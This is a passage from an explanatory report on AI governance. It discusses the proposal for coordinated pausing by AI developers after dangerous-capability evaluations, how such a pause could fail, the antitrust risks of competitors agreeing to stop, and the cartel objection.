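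The loss of customers to competitors is harder to prevent. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that developers stop together. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development work.
3. Other developers hear of the result and pause related work.
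4. They analyse the danger and put safeguards in place.
5. Each resumes only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise a coordinated pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with one another, or hire the same auditor and promise to pause if any of their models fails. A law could also require them to pause. The scheme is still a proposal and focuses on development, but developers could apply the same steps to a jailbreak that works on several deployed models. If they all switched off the affected feature on the same day, none would lose customers to the others for doing so.

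A joint pause could fail because one developer stays out or cheats, or because a false alarm at one company interrupts everyone's work. It might also make developers less willing to report a dangerous result, since reporting it would force the whole industry to stop.

#### The antitrust problem

Competitors who agree to stop selling a product may be breaking the law. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a deal between competitors to restrict output or innovation, which the Sherman Act prohibits. A 1984 law, now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, treats some joint projects more leniently, but the firm considers that protection only partial. Amodei therefore asked in September for an antitrust waiver that would let developers discuss joint limits, as Miller (2026) notes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination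 Amid Antitrust Debate*.

The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel, because Anthropic and other large companies could bear the new burdens and smaller ones couldn't. This is a serious objection to an open-ended limit on the whole industry, because the companies that agree to slow down also benefit from weaker competition. It has less force against a pause of a few days for one feature with a demonstrated flaw, particularly if an independent body decides when the pause ends.

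Developers can also reduce the legal risk by sharing the technical details of a hazard and deciding separately what to do, but then they have no assurance that others will stop too. A legal duty to pause would provide that assurance without an agreement between companies, and the regulator could include developers that would never have joined voluntarily. But the regulator could be wrong about the hazard and take every comparable model offline at once, leaving customers with no competitor to switch to. A joint suspension therefore needs stronger evidence than a suspension of one model, or at least a shorter time limit.
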